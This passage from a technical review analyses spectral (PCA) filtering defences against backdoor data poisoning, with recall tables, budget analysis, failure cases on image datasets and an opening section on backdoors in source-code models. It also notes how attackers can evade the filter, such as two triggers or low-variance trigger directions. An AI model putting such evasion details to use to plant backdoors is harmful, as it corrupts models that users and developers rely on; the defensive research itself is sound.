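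The eigenvalue must be expressed in units of the noise variance σ², which the defender has to estimate. Lee and colleagues start by treating the average variance over all dimensions as noise. They then estimate the spikes, subtract their contribution from the total variance, and repeat until the estimate converges. In the running example, the first guess is within 0.03%, because the single spike adds only about 1.1 to a total of 4,096.

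Small errors matter near the noise edge because recall changes sharply over a narrow range of top eigenvalues. At γ = 0.8, the filter goes from useless to 94% recall as the top eigenvalue rises by only 9%, from 3.59 (the noise edge) to 3.90.

At θ = 1.2, the eigenvalue is 3.67 and the true recall is 67%. The table shows what a defender would predict using the wrong noise variance.

| Error in the noise variance | Eigenvalue after scaling | Estimated θ | Predicted recall |
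|---|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 3.74 | 1.35 | 81% |
| None | 3.67 | 1.20 | 67% |
| 2% too high | 3.59 | 0.97 | 27% |
| 3% too high | 3.56 | none, below the edge | 7.5% |

The eigenvalue also varies by chance between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 5,000 examples. An error of that size moves the prediction to roughly 57% or 74%, depending on its direction, even if the defender knows the noise variance exactly.

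The absence of a clear outlier is weak evidence that filtering would be useless, so it isn't a good reason to wait. In a class with 5% poison and the aspect ratio that Zhang and Wang simulated, the filter would already have a recall of about 90% at the spike strength where their test first flagged an outlier.

On real representations, a bigger problem is that clean data also produce outliers. In Tran and colleagues' bird class, the two largest variances were 285 and 249 before they added any poison. If a defender assumes that the second is at the noise edge and sets the noise variance accordingly, the top eigenvalue at γ = 0.8 becomes 4.11, which gives θ = 1.9. With ε set to 5%, the predicted recall is 98%, even though the class contains no poison.

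Li, Li and Yao (2026), in *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean*, explain why the eigenvalue can't distinguish a shifted minority from a direction in which the clean data vary more. They proved that both produce an outlier at the position given by the usual formula. When both are present, each outlier stays where it would have been without the other.

They also propose distinguishing the two kinds of outlier by adding an artificial shift in a random direction to half or all of the examples and recomputing the eigenvalues. Outliers caused by a shifted group move, while those caused by ordinary variation stay within about n^(−1/2) of their old positions. In simulations with 900 dimensions and 1,000 samples, this method recovered the clean data's main direction with an average cosine above 0.95, whereas the robust alternatives they tested did little better than a random direction.

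Li and colleagues designed their method to repair PCA, not to find the shifted examples, so a defender would need to change it before using it on a poisoned class. It assumes that the clean data have a mean of zero. Subtracting the class average, as the filter does, doesn't solve this, because it makes the real and artificial shifts almost uncorrelated across examples, and the artificial one no longer moves the poison's eigenvalue. A defender would need a separate estimate of the clean mean, for example from a small set of trusted images. The method also works best when the shifted group is large. In their tests with ten samples per dimension, it became fully reliable only when that group made up about a quarter of the data.

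## Choosing the removal budget when ε is uncertain

The predictions so far assume a removal budget of 1.5 times the true poison fraction. A defender can choose a different multiple but rarely knows the fraction. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, object that the budget in SPECTRE, the defence by Hayase and colleagues, depends on a poison count that no defender has.

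### What a larger multiple buys

The table gives predicted recall and precision for three budgets, with γ = 0.8 and 5% poison.

| Spike strength θ | Budget ε: recall / precision | Budget 1.5ε: recall / precision | Budget 2ε: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 or less | 5% / 5% | 7.5% / 5% | 10% / 5% |
| 1.2 | 57% / 57% | 67% / 44% | 73% / 37% |
| 1.6 | 85% / 85% | 94% / 62% | 96% / 48% |
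| 2.0 | 94% / 94% | 99% / 66% | 99.6% / 50% |

In a class of 5,000 examples with θ = 1.6, the first 250 removals catch about 212 of the 250 poisoned examples. The next 125 catch 22 more, and the 125 after that catch only 7. Later removals catch fewer because the filter starts in the far tails and works toward the centre, where clean examples are much more common.

At a budget of ε, about one in three examples at the cut-off is poisoned. The proportion falls to one in 12 at 1.5ε and one in 29 at 2ε. Since one in 20 examples in the class is poisoned, any example the filter removes beyond about 1.75ε is less likely to be poisoned than one drawn at random from the class.

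Stopping at 1.5ε therefore makes sense if missing one poisoned example does as much harm as losing 11 clean ones. For the same stopping point to make sense, that number would have to be only 5 or 6 at θ = 1.2 and more than 50 at θ = 2, so no single ratio of harms justifies a factor of 1.5 in all these cases.

Below the BBP threshold, the filter does no better than random removal, whatever multiple of ε is removed. Reaching 90% recall therefore means discarding 90% of the class, which is a budget of 18ε when ε = 5%.

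Hayase and colleagues tested how sensitive SPECTRE is to the budget, using three pixel attacks with 500, 250 and 125 poisoned images. Recall changed little once they had removed as many images as the attacker had added. When they removed the usual 1.5 times that number, SPECTRE caught 500, 237 and 122 of the poisoned images. This doesn't show that the plain filter is insensitive to its budget, because SPECTRE also rescales the data and combines several leading directions in its score, which separated the groups well in these attacks. Recall in the bottom row of the table is almost as flat, but at θ = 1.2 it is still rising at a budget of 2ε.

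### A wrong guess of the poison fraction

Suppose θ is 1.6 and the true poison fraction is 5%, but the defender applies the 1.5 rule to a guess other than 5%. The class again has 5,000 examples.

| Guess | Removed | Poisoned caught | Poisoned left | Clean lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 188 | 179 | 71 | 9 |
| 5% | 375 | 234 | 16 | 141 |
| 10% | 750 | 245 | 5 | 505 |

Guessing half the true fraction caps recall at 75%, because the filter then removes only three quarters as many examples as there are poisoned ones. Even with a perfect eigenvector, 62 poisoned examples would remain. Guessing double the true fraction removes 364 more clean examples than the correct guess does, but only 11 more poisoned ones.

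The 1.5 rule removes 1.5 times the guessed fraction of poisoned points, which protects against a guess that is too low. Recall can still reach 100% as long as the guess is at least two thirds of the true fraction. When the clean and poisoned groups are far apart, this protection is almost the only benefit of removing more than ε.

### Classes with no poison

The filter applies its budget to every label, so a high guess for ε also removes more clean data from the classes without poison. Doubling the guess from 5% to 10% increases the number of examples removed from each clean class of 5,000 from 375 to 750.

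Dey and Islam measured this loss of clean data for an attack called FLIP, which leaves every image unchanged and flips 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. In a version meant to make the network classify trucks as deer, the spectral filter had to remove a quarter of every class to catch 90% of the flipped labels. It discarded 12,500 images, 11,145 of them clean. In another version, with dogs and cats, removing half of every class caught only 76% of the flipped labels.

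A better ranking reduced the number of clean images removed far more than any change of budget could. Dey and Islam also compared each image with the average of each class, using representations from a network trained without the labels. On the truck attack, this method reached 90% recall by removing 1,419 images, only 69 of them clean.

Outlier scores aren't comparable between classes, so ranking all the classes together can remove many clean examples. Dey and Islam tried this with SPECTRE on the dog attack, removing the 2,728 highest-scoring examples in the whole dataset. Of these, 2,372 came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison, and recall was 23%. Removing the same number from that class alone raised recall to 80%. The plain filter has the same problem. In the measurements by Tran and colleagues, clean bird images varied more than clean cat images, so a pooled ranking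 would remove too many bird images.

Hayase and colleagues instead find the attacked class first. For each label, they run their filter, estimate the covariance of the remaining examples, use it to rescale the whole class, and average the outlier scores. The label with the highest average was the attacked class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. However, this procedure picks a class even when the dataset has no poison.

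*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) varies the number of suspected classes with the confidence of the detection. Its method makes a trained model unlearn those classes instead of filtering examples, but the budget problem is similar. Varying the number gave a recall of 95.5%, with 0.66 classes wrongly treated on average. Always treating the three most suspicious classes gave a lower recall, 92.1%, and wrongly treated 2.08 classes on average.

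### Removing from one side only

Because the filter squares the projections, about 104 of the 141 clean examples it discards at θ = 1.6 and a budget of 1.5ε lie on the side away from the poison. Removing only from the poisoned side changes recall as follows:

| Budget | Recall, both sides | Recall, poisoned side only |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 85% | 91% |
| 1.5ε | 94% | 98% |
| 2ε | 96% | 99% |

A one-sided cut with a budget of ε comes close to the standard rule's recall and loses only 23 clean examples instead of 141.

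The longer tail usually shows which side to cut. In the two-group model, the skewness of the projections is

skewness = ε(1−ε)(1−2ε)D³ / [1 + ε(1−ε)D²]^(3/2)

and the longer tail is on the poisoned side whenever ε is below one half. At θ = 1.6 the skewness is 1.1, with a random error of about 0.03 for 5,000 examples. Even at θ = 1.0, where the filter barely works, it is 0.13, nearly four times its random error.

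If skewed clean data make the longer tail unreliable, a defender could use trusted images from the class to check which side the poison is on. Poison pulls the class average toward itself, so the trusted images should fall, on average, slightly on the opposite side of the class average. At θ = 1.6 the shift is only 0.2 noise standard deviations, so detecting it at two standard errors takes about 100 trusted images.

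An attacker can defeat the one-sided cut by using two triggers. Suppose each trigger accounts for half the poison, and their mean gaps are equally long and perpendicular. The variance is then slightly larger along the difference between the two gaps than along their sum. Projecting onto the difference puts the two halves on opposite sides, so a one-sided cut would miss one of them. The skewness would be close to zero, and a defender who sees this should cut both tails.

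### Recomputing the eigenvector

In the two-group model, a second filtering pass fails to catch the poisoned examples that survive the first. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, computes a new eigenvector from the rest and filters again, but the first pass weakens the spike that the second depends on.

At θ = 1.6, the first pass leaves about 16 poisoned examples among 4,625. Even if they keep the full mean gap, their spike strength is only 0.12, far below the new threshold of 0.93. A second pass would remove another 347 examples, only one or two of them poisoned. At θ = 1.2, the first pass leaves 83 poisoned examples with a spike strength of 0.45, which is also below the threshold. With 5% poison and γ = 0.8, the spike strength of the surviving poison is below the threshold whatever the initial spike strength was.

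Splitting one budget between two passes is worse than using it all at once. If the defender removes 125 examples and then recomputes the outlier scores, nearly all of the 125 are poisoned. But the remaining poison has a spike strength of 0.85, just below the threshold of 0.91, so the other 250 removals catch little of it. Total recall is a little over 50%, compared with 94% for a single pass.

Repeated passes, like those of the 2016 filter, can help when the poison lies along several directions or when a few very noisy clean examples dominate the first eigenvector. SPECTRE uses repeated filtering only to estimate the clean mean and covariance, then makes its final removals all at once.

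A more promising kind of repetition keeps the poison in the data and concentrates it. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) sorts examples by training loss, because networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. It selects the half with the lowest loss, makes the network unlearn the other half, and sorts again. The 10,000 examples with the lowest loss then contain a very high share of poison, which gives the next round a better start. This is harder with spectral scores, because selecting the largest projections stretches the data along the old eigenvector, so PCA would tend to find the same direction again.

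### Budgets set from the data

Some recent filters set the removal budget automatically. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for collections of images with captions or other text. It ranks the examples in five ways and counts how many of the rankings place each example in the top 10%. For each candidate budget p, it calculates c, the average count among the examples it would remove minus the average among the rest. It chooses the budget with the largest value of p(c − 2), which favors a larger budget only while the removed examples stand out clearly. A further step looks for phrases that the suspicious examples share and can change the selection.

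Across 19 attacks, this method removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In five of the attacks, the success rate was between 59% and 100% after removal with a fixed budget of 5%, but at most 3.2% with the adaptive budget. When Li and colleagues raised the poison fraction of one attack to 20%, its success rate was 97.6% with the fixed budget and 4.0% with the adaptive one.

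But when they lowered the same attack's poison fraction below 5%, the method missed the poison at all four levels they tried. It also removed 5–10% of the data in collections that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources. A data-driven budget can adapt to the amount of poison only if the ranking can find the poison, and the budget doesn't necessarily fall to zero when there is none.

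*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for a filter that starts from examples already known to be poisoned or clean. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught more than 480 of 500 poisoned images by removing 769 to 995 images, or 1.5 to 2 times the number poisoned. Another method, Meta-Sift, always removed 1,000 images but caught at most 105 of the poisoned ones. Both methods removed enough images to catch all 500, so Meta-Sift did worse because its ranking was less accurate.

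### How much poison can safely remain

A filter only has to remove enough poison that retraining doesn't reinstall the backdoor. Hayase and colleagues ran the plain PCA filter on several one-pixel attacks with 500 poisoned images and retrained the network. Before filtering, each attack succeeded at least 94% of the time.

| Attack | Poisoned left | Recall | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
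| Trucks labelled as deer | 29 | 94% | 0.4% |
| Horses labelled as airplanes | 41 | 92% | 4% |
| Dogs labelled as cats | 77 | 85% | 36% |
| Birds labelled as dogs | 83 | 83% | 68% |
| Airplanes labelled as trucks | 103 | 79% | 66% |

For these attacks, leaving a few dozen more poisoned images in the data can turn a harmless remainder into a working backdoor. The safe number also depends on the trigger. For the one-pixel attack on the deer class, the limit of around 64 images is optimistic, since the full results by Hayase and colleagues give a success rate of 7.5% with 31 poisoned images and 33% with 62. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, the success rate was 32% with 31 images and 74% with 62.

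Li and colleagues (TraceGuard) found that an attack on an image-text model was even harder to stop. Their filter caught 91% of the poison, but the attack succeeded as often as before. When they removed only the poison that the filter had detected, the success rate was still 79%. Removing all of the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a possible explanation. He studied kernel ridge regression, which he uses as a model of very wide neural networks, with m nearly identical poisoned examples. Their effect on the output for a triggered input is proportional to

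m / (m + m₀)

where m₀ depends on the kernel and the amount of regularisation. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. If an attacker uses ten times m₀, the effect is 91% of its maximum. Removing half the poison lowers it only to 83%, and removing 90% lowers it to 50%. It takes a recall of 99% to bring it down to 9%.

This could also explain why, against an attacker who knew about the defence, catching 45% of the flipped labels protected the retrained network about as well as catching 28%. Dey and Islam conclude from this result that beyond some point, catching more poison no longer helps. But both recalls are low, and if damage levels off as poison increases, most of the benefit comes from removing the last part of the poison.

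The strength of the trigger matters too. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed linear classifiers trained on two Gaussian classes, with the dimension and the number of examples growing in proportion. The attacker chooses the strength s of the trigger in the training data, while the strength at test time is fixed. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier learns to put on the trigger is close to

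w = As / (B + Cs²)

The weight rises with s, peaks at s = √(B/C) and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to fit them. Flynn and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes. Attack success, averaged over 25 runs, again peaked at a moderate training strength.

Their formula can also predict the weight after filtering, because A and C are both nearly proportional to the poison fraction when it is small. If the attacker chose the best strength for the unfiltered data, a filter with recall R leaves about 2(1−R)/(2−R) of the original weight. Catching half the poison leaves 67%, and catching 94% leaves 11%. A trigger three times as strong starts at only 60% of the peak weight, but filtering with 94% recall leaves it at 23% of the peak, about twice as much as with the weaker trigger. For very strong triggers,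 the theory predicts that removing some of the poison slightly increases the weight.

An attacker can't exploit this freely, since a stronger trigger also widens the mean gap and makes the poison easier to catch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that attacks with fewer poisoned examples are harder to detect but also weaker and less robust. The attacker may gain most by choosing the trigger's direction. Flynn and colleagues showed that, for squared loss, an attack of a given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least. Plain PCA is also least likely to find the poison along that direction.

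These theories describe linear or kernel models, and neither gives a safe number of poisoned examples to leave in a real network's training data. The experiments suggest aiming for a recall well above 90%. A defender can test the result only for triggers they already suspect.

### What the lost clean data cost

A moderate budget barely lowers average accuracy. In the pixel attacks on the deer class, Hayase and colleagues removed up to 750 images, and clean accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.5%. Larger removals lower accuracy noticeably. On the truck attack, Dey and Islam found that using SPECTRE to delete 20% of every class gave an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 92.2% for their own method, which deleted 6% of the data.

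Average accuracy can hide a more serious loss, because the filter treats a rare but valid group just like a poisoned one. If an unusual breed makes up 5% of a clean class and its spike strength is 1.6, the filter removes 94% of that breed but only 7.5% of the class. If the retrained network then misclassifies every image of the breed, overall test accuracy across ten equally large classes falls by only half a percentage point.

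Removing clean data might also strengthen an attack. In a one-pixel experiment by Hayase and colleagues, the plain filter removed 188 clean images and none of the 125 poisoned ones, and attack success rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. They attribute the rise to the lost clean images. But the removal raised the poison fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%, and each result comes from a single training run. In a three-pixel attack with the same number of poisoned images, the filter also removed none of them, yet success fell from 62% to 35%. Random variation between runs more likely explains both changes.

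A defender can lose less clean data by inspecting the flagged images before deleting them. This is practical for a few hundred images, and a truck labelled as a deer is easy to spot. Checking some images just inside the cut-off also shows whether the budget is about right. If a third of them are poisoned, the budget is too small, and if almost none are, a larger budget would mostly remove clean data. Inspection doesn't work for attacks whose poisoned images match their labels, or below the BBP threshold, where images near the cut-off are no more likely to be poisoned than any others.

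## How the filter fared on image data, 2019 to 2021

After the filter's early success on CIFAR-10, two teams tested it against other attacks, and in many runs it didn't catch a single poisoned image. Saha and colleagues reported such failures in 2019. Hayase and colleagues followed in 2021 with a much larger set of runs, in which they varied the number of poisoned images. Comparing their counts of poisoned images caught with the predicted recall shows which assumptions of the two-group model fail.

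### Removal counts for eight attacks on one class

Hayase and colleagues poisoned the deer class of CIFAR-10, trained a 32-layer ResNet and removed 1.5 times as many images as they had poisoned. Each cell below gives the number of poisoned images the plain filter caught, then its recall and precision. The last row shows what random removal would achieve.

| Attack | 500 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 125 poisoned |
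|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471 (94%, 63%) | 103 (41%, 27%) | 0 |
| Two pixels | 172 (34%, 23%) | 9 (4%, 2%) | 0 |
| Three pixels | 147 (29%, 20%) | 0 | 0 |
| One wave pattern | 19 (4%, 3%) | 2 (1%, 1%) | 0 |
| Two wave patterns | 176 (35%, 23%) | 10 (4%, 3%) | 0 |
| Label-consistent, ℓ₂ version | 500 (100%, 67%) | 250 (100%, 67%) | 1 (1%, 1%) |
| Label-consistent, ℓ∞ version | 500 (100%, 67%) | 250 (100%, 67%) | 0 |
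| Label-consistent, GAN version | 500 (100%, 67%) | 47 (19%, 13%) | 28 (22%, 15%) |
| Random removal | 68 (14%, 9%) | 18 (7%, 5%) | 4.6 (4%, 2%) |

In the label-consistent attacks, each poisoned image looks like its labeled class. The three versions differ in how the attacker alters the images.

The filter also failed against some strong attacks. With 250 poisoned images, every attack in the table except the GAN version succeeded more than 88% of the time. With 500 poisoned images, the single wave pattern succeeded 97.5% of the time, yet the filter caught only 19 of the 500. This attack is an exception to the original CIFAR-10 results, which had suggested that the filter works best against the most effective backdoors.

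### How closely the drop matches the prediction

The one-pixel attack comes closest to the predicted curve. In the two-group model, the only unknown is the mean gap, and a gap of 5.05σ reproduces the 471 images caught in the largest run. This is almost the same as the gap of 5σ assumed in the running case. If the gap stays the same in the smaller runs, the model makes these predictions:

| Poisoned images | Spike strength θ | BBP threshold | Predicted number caught | Number caught |
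|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.11 | 0.86 | 471 (fitted) | 471 |
| 250 | 1.16 | 0.88 | 160 | 103 |
| 125 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 4.6 | 0 |

The predicted recall for 250 images is too high, but recall is so sensitive near the threshold that a gap only 6% smaller would match the observed value. A slightly smaller gap is plausible because the attack's success rate was also lower, at 89% instead of 94%.

The drop for the ℓ₂ attack is steeper than the model predicts, unless the gap shrank. The filter needs a gap of at least about 6.9σ to catch all 250 images. With the same gap and 125 images, the spike would still be above the threshold, and the filter should have caught about 100 of them. It caught one, although the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. The gap would have to be at least 12% smaller in the second run just to bring the spike down to the threshold.

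Hayase and colleagues also ran the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes. Over all ten pairs, the filter caught between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images, with an average recall of 78%. With 125 poisoned images, it caught at most 15 in nine of the pairs. In the tenth, birds labelled as dogs, it caught 94 (75%), compared with 83% when there were 500. To fit both results for that pair, the gap would have to be 4.5σ with 500 poisoned images and 6.8σ with 125. Each run used a newly trained network, so the gap could vary, but it is strange that a quarter of the poison would produce a gap about 50% larger.

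### Fewer than random removal would catch

The zeros in the table are more informative than the drop. If sampling noise makes the eigenvector useless, the filter should do as well as removing images at random. When 125 of the 5,125 images are poisoned, the filter removes about 188 images. Removing that many at random would catch 4.6 poisoned images on average, and the probability of catching none is about 0.9%.

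Hayase and colleagues report 26 runs with 125 poisoned images, counting all attacks and class pairs. The filter removed none of the poisoned images in 17 of those runs. With random removal, we would expect fewer than one such run.

Some larger runs are even harder to explain by chance. In the three-pixel attack with 250 images, the filter caught none. Random removal would have caught about 18, and its probability of catching none is less than one in 100 million. The filter also caught none of 500 deer images that were labelled as automobiles and carried one of three triggers, where random removal would have caught 68.

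The two-group model cannot produce these results at any spike strength or aspect ratio. Any separation between the groups places the poisoned images farther from the class average than the clean ones, so the predicted recall never falls below that of random removal. Something must have given the poisoned images lower outlier scores than the clean ones.

Saha and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier. They ran the filter on ten pairs of ImageNet categories, flagging 135 of the 900 images in each target category. Random flagging would have caught about 15 of the 100 poisoned images in each. The filter caught 55 in one pair, 8 in another and none in the other eight. In total, it caught 63 of 1,000, less than half the 150 expected by chance.

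They attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images. Retraining only the last layer of the network may have contributed. Tran and colleagues had relied on training to make the trigger more prominent in the representations, which can't happen in frozen layers. But a small gap would only explain recall falling to about 15%. For any one pair, the probability of flagging no poisoned images by chance is about three in 100 million.

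The filter also did poorly in later tests on other image datasets, though not necessarily worse than chance. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that removing the 15% of images with the highest outlier scores caught less than half of the poison on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), which combined several attacks in one training set, the filter was the best of the established defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on GTSRB.

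### When clean variation takes over the eigenvector

Hayase and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to the unequal variance of clean data, which can make the top eigenvector follow ordinary variation among clean images instead of the difference between the poisoned and clean means. In the two-pixel attack with 250 images, the poisoned and clean images were indistinguishable when plotted along the top two eigenvectors. Another pair of directions separated them, but the representations varied much less along those directions.

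This account also explains recall below chance. If the top eigenvector follows differences in background among pictures of deer, the highest scores go to deer with unusual backgrounds. The poisoned images all started as pictures of trucks and share a trigger, so the network may give them similar representations. They could then cluster closely near the class average along the background direction, and the filter never removes images there.

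The poisoned group doesn't have to be very narrow. If clean projections follow a bell curve, removing 188 clean images puts the cut-off about 2.1 standard deviations from the centre. If the poisoned group has the same centre and three quarters of the clean spread, the filter would catch 0.7 of 125 poisoned images on average, and none in about half of all runs. Catching none of 250 would typically require about 0.6 of the clean spread, and none of 500 a little less than half. (Clean data with heavier tails than a bell curve would produce the same result with a less narrow poisoned group.)

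Competition between two directions can also cause an abrupt drop, even with unlimited data. The bird-class measurements by Tran and colleagues allow a rough calculation, taking the variance within the groups along the mean gap to be about 90, the low end of the range found earlier. If the gap stays the same, the total variance along it changes as follows:

| Poisoned images | Added by the poison | Total along the gap | Largest clean variance | Direction with more variance |
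|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 384 | 474 | 285 | Mean gap |
| 250 | 210 | 300 | 285 | Mean gap, barely |
| 125 | 110 | 200 | 285 | Clean variation |

If the two directions are perpendicular, the top eigenvector switches from one to the other when their variances cross, which here happens between 125 and 250 poisoned images. The overlap drops from 1 to 0, and recall can fall from nearly complete to below chance. This switch fits the ℓ₂ attack better than the gradual loss of overlap that sampling noise causes. The abrupt drop in the one-pixel attack is weak evidence for the BBP formula because both mechanisms would produce it.

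A few unusually noisy clean images could also receive the highest outlier scores and push recall below chance, but the whitening tests make this less likely to be the main cause.

Hayase and colleagues rescale the data to even out the clean variances, a step called whitening. They tested its effect on the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images. Their method caught none of these without whitening, 51 when they whitened with the covariance of the whole class, and 124 when they used an estimate of the clean covariance that tolerates some poison. All three versions used the same number of images and the same kind of score, which combines several leading directions. The data therefore contained enough information to find nearly all the poison despite sampling noise. If a few noisy clean images had been the main problem, they would probably still have stood out after whitening.

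### How unequal the variances are

Unequal variance is normal in trained networks. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) describes it with a power law, in which the j-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance is proportional to

j^(−α)

for some positive α. The two-group model corresponds to α = 0 for the clean data. If α is 1 and there are 4,096 dimensions, the top direction has about 460 times the average variance and 11% of the total. A mean gap along a typical direction would have to add hundreds of times the average variance before it became the top eigenvector. In the two-group model with γ = 0.8, adding 0.9 times the noise variance is enough to start affecting the eigenvector.

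Sampling noise is less of a problem when a few directions contain much of the variance, because 5,000 images are then enough to estimate those directions fairly well. The filter can still fail after computing the top eigenvector accurately, because the true top eigenvector is the wrong direction for separating poisoned images from clean ones.

In *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) cite studies that found power laws in vision models and large language models. They also solve the equations for training a wide two-layer linear network. The eigenvalues start with the same power law as the input data. As the network learns, their decay becomes steeper and then partly flattens again. The strength of the competition a poison faces may therefore depend on training time as well as on the images.

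A power law also makes it hard to tell from the eigenvalues whether a class contains poison. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) points out that the spectra of real images form a continuous hierarchy, without a clear boundary between noise and spikes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) similarly notes that, unless the group means are large, the spectrum of a network's features may have no outliers, even though anyone who knew the groups could still measure their means.

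### An overlap of 0.66 that still missed 118 images

Whitening makes the clean data fit the model better, but not necessarily the poisoned data. For the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues measured an angle of 35.7° between the top eigenvector and the mean gap after whitening, which is an overlap of 0.66. When they scored the images by their projection on this eigenvector alone, they missed 118 of the 500, for a recall of 76% and a precision of 51%. The plain filter had missed only 29 without whitening.

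Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large angle. In the settings they plot, they reduced the representations to at most 100 dimensions before whitening. With 5,500 images, that gives an aspect ratio below 0.02. In the two-group model, a recall of 76% at this overlap corresponds to a separation of 2.8 and a spike strength of about 1.0. But a spike that strong should have given an overlap of at least 0.96, or an angle of at most 11°, so no spike strength fits both the measured recall and the measured angle. These limits are approximate because the dimensions were chosen from the same data.

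The model fails here because it assumes that poisoned and clean examples scatter equally around their means. After whitening, the poisoned images in this attack varied widely along many directions. If their covariance is P and the clean covariance is the identity matrix, the covariance of the whole class is

Cov(x) = (1−ε)I + εP + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The separation formula replaces P with I, which leaves Δ as the only special direction. If P is large in some other direction, the top eigenvector moves away from Δ, however much data the defender has. If 500 poisoned images have 100 times the clean variance in one direction, that variance adds as much to the total as a mean gap of about 10σ.

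A wide scatter also changes what happens after projection. The formula treats both groups as bell curves with the same width, so as the gap grows, almost all of the poisoned group moves past the cut-off together. A much wider group always leaves some of its members near the class average. For example, a poisoned group centred three clean standard deviations away, with five times the clean spread, would leave about 118 of 500 images inside the cut-off. Doubling the distance would still leave about 70, whereas it would leave none if the two groups had equal spread.

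The other scores that Hayase and colleagues tried support this explanation. When they scored each whitened image by its squared length, which adds up its variation in every direction, they missed 3 of the 500. A score that gives more weight to the leading directions without ignoring the others missed none. But the best score depends on the attack. In a three-pixel attack with 62 poisoned images, most of the poison's variance lay along one direction, and scoring by the single projection missed 5 of them, while scoring by squared length missed 22.

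An overlap of 0.66 is therefore not enough to predict recall. In the two-group model, the same overlap at this poison fraction and an aspect ratio of 0.74 would mean a separation of about 4.2 and a recall of about 96%.

### Do deep representations behave like Gaussian mixtures?

Some research suggests that Gaussian models describe trained networks better than these failures imply. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…* (Seddik, Louart and colleagues, 2020) studies the matrix of dot products between examples. When the data are centred, the top eigenvector of this matrix gives the filter's scores. The paper proves that, for a broad family of distributions, the matrix's large-scale behaviour depends only on each group's mean and covariance.

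This family includes the representations of images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns Gaussian noise into pictures. Each layer between the noise and the final representation can stretch distances only by a limited factor. As long as the total stretching stays limited, the representations keep enough of the regularity of Gaussian data for the proof to work.

The paper also tested the theory on 1,500 pictures of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, using three standard image networks. The eigenvalues and two leading eigenvectors closely matched those of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances, both for GAN pictures and for real photographs from ImageNet.

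This result supports replacing real representations with Gaussian ones, as long as the covariances are correct. Seddik and colleagues also expect a threshold below which the leading eigenvectors contain no information about the groups. But its position depends on the covariances, which can differ between groups and between directions. Their work therefore does not support the assumption that all variances are equal, which leads to the simple threshold √γ.

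Their test also differs from the filter's task. It used three ordinary food categories, whereas the filter has to find a small group of poisoned images that the network had trained on. It also compared the overall shape of the spectrum and the leading eigenvectors, but recall depends on the few per cent of images with the highest scores.

In *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on images from diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. The error rates matched those for Gaussian mixtures with the same means and covariances. This agreement is still unproven, because existing proofs require the variance to stay within fixed limits in every direction, and the eigenvalues of these images looked like a power law. They also describe earlier tests in which Gaussian predictions worked for simple pictures of digits and clothing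 but failed for unprocessed CIFAR-10 images.

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) shows that a single Gaussian can sometimes replace a mixture, but the theorem assumes that every group in the mixture has the same covariance. The one-pixel attack doesn't meet that condition because its poison is widely scattered.

Even the correct means and covariances may not be enough to predict recall. In *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, Mai and Liao (2024) proved that, for linear classifiers trained on two groups, Gaussian predictions of accuracy hold only if the variation along the directions that distinguish the groups is itself Gaussian. In simulations with 600 points in 200 dimensions, they replaced Gaussian noise with uniform noise in every direction except the one that distinguished the groups, and the distribution of the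 classifier's scores still matched the Gaussian prediction. When they replaced the noise only in that one direction, the distribution changed shape.

The filter ranks examples by a projection, as a trained classifier does, so the shape of the poisoned group matters in the same way. Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned images in the two-pixel attack split into several distinct clusters. An estimate of how many of those images fall inside the cut-off could be badly wrong if it is based on a single bell curve, even one with the correct mean and variance, because a whole cluster may lie on one side of the cut-off.

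## Filtering text and code at very small poison fractions, 2020 to 2026

In the image experiments, every poisoned example carried the same label, so the filter could score one class of about 5,000 images at a time. Models that write text or code produce sequences of words rather than class labels, so a defender may have to score the whole training set at once. The poison is then a much smaller share of what the filter inspects.

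### Adapting the filter to source code

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) trained models to predict a function's name from its code, using about 490,000 Java functions and 408,000 Python functions. Their trigger was dead code, such as a print statement behind a condition that is never true. It was either the same in every poisoned function (a fixed trigger) or varied at random (a grammatical trigger). They gave the poisoned functions either a single false name (a static target) or their correct names with the word "new" in front (a dynamic target).

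They kept the 1.5ε budget but scored each example by the length of its projection on the top ten eigenvectors together:

s = √[((x − x̄)·v₁)² + … + ((x − x̄)·v₁₀)²]

They reasoned that dead code changes a program's structure and may therefore show up in several directions. They also compared two representations, the encoder output and the context vectors. The encoder output summarises the whole function before the model starts writing a name. Context vectors describe the parts of the code the model uses for each word of the name, and an example's score is that of its highest-scoring vector.

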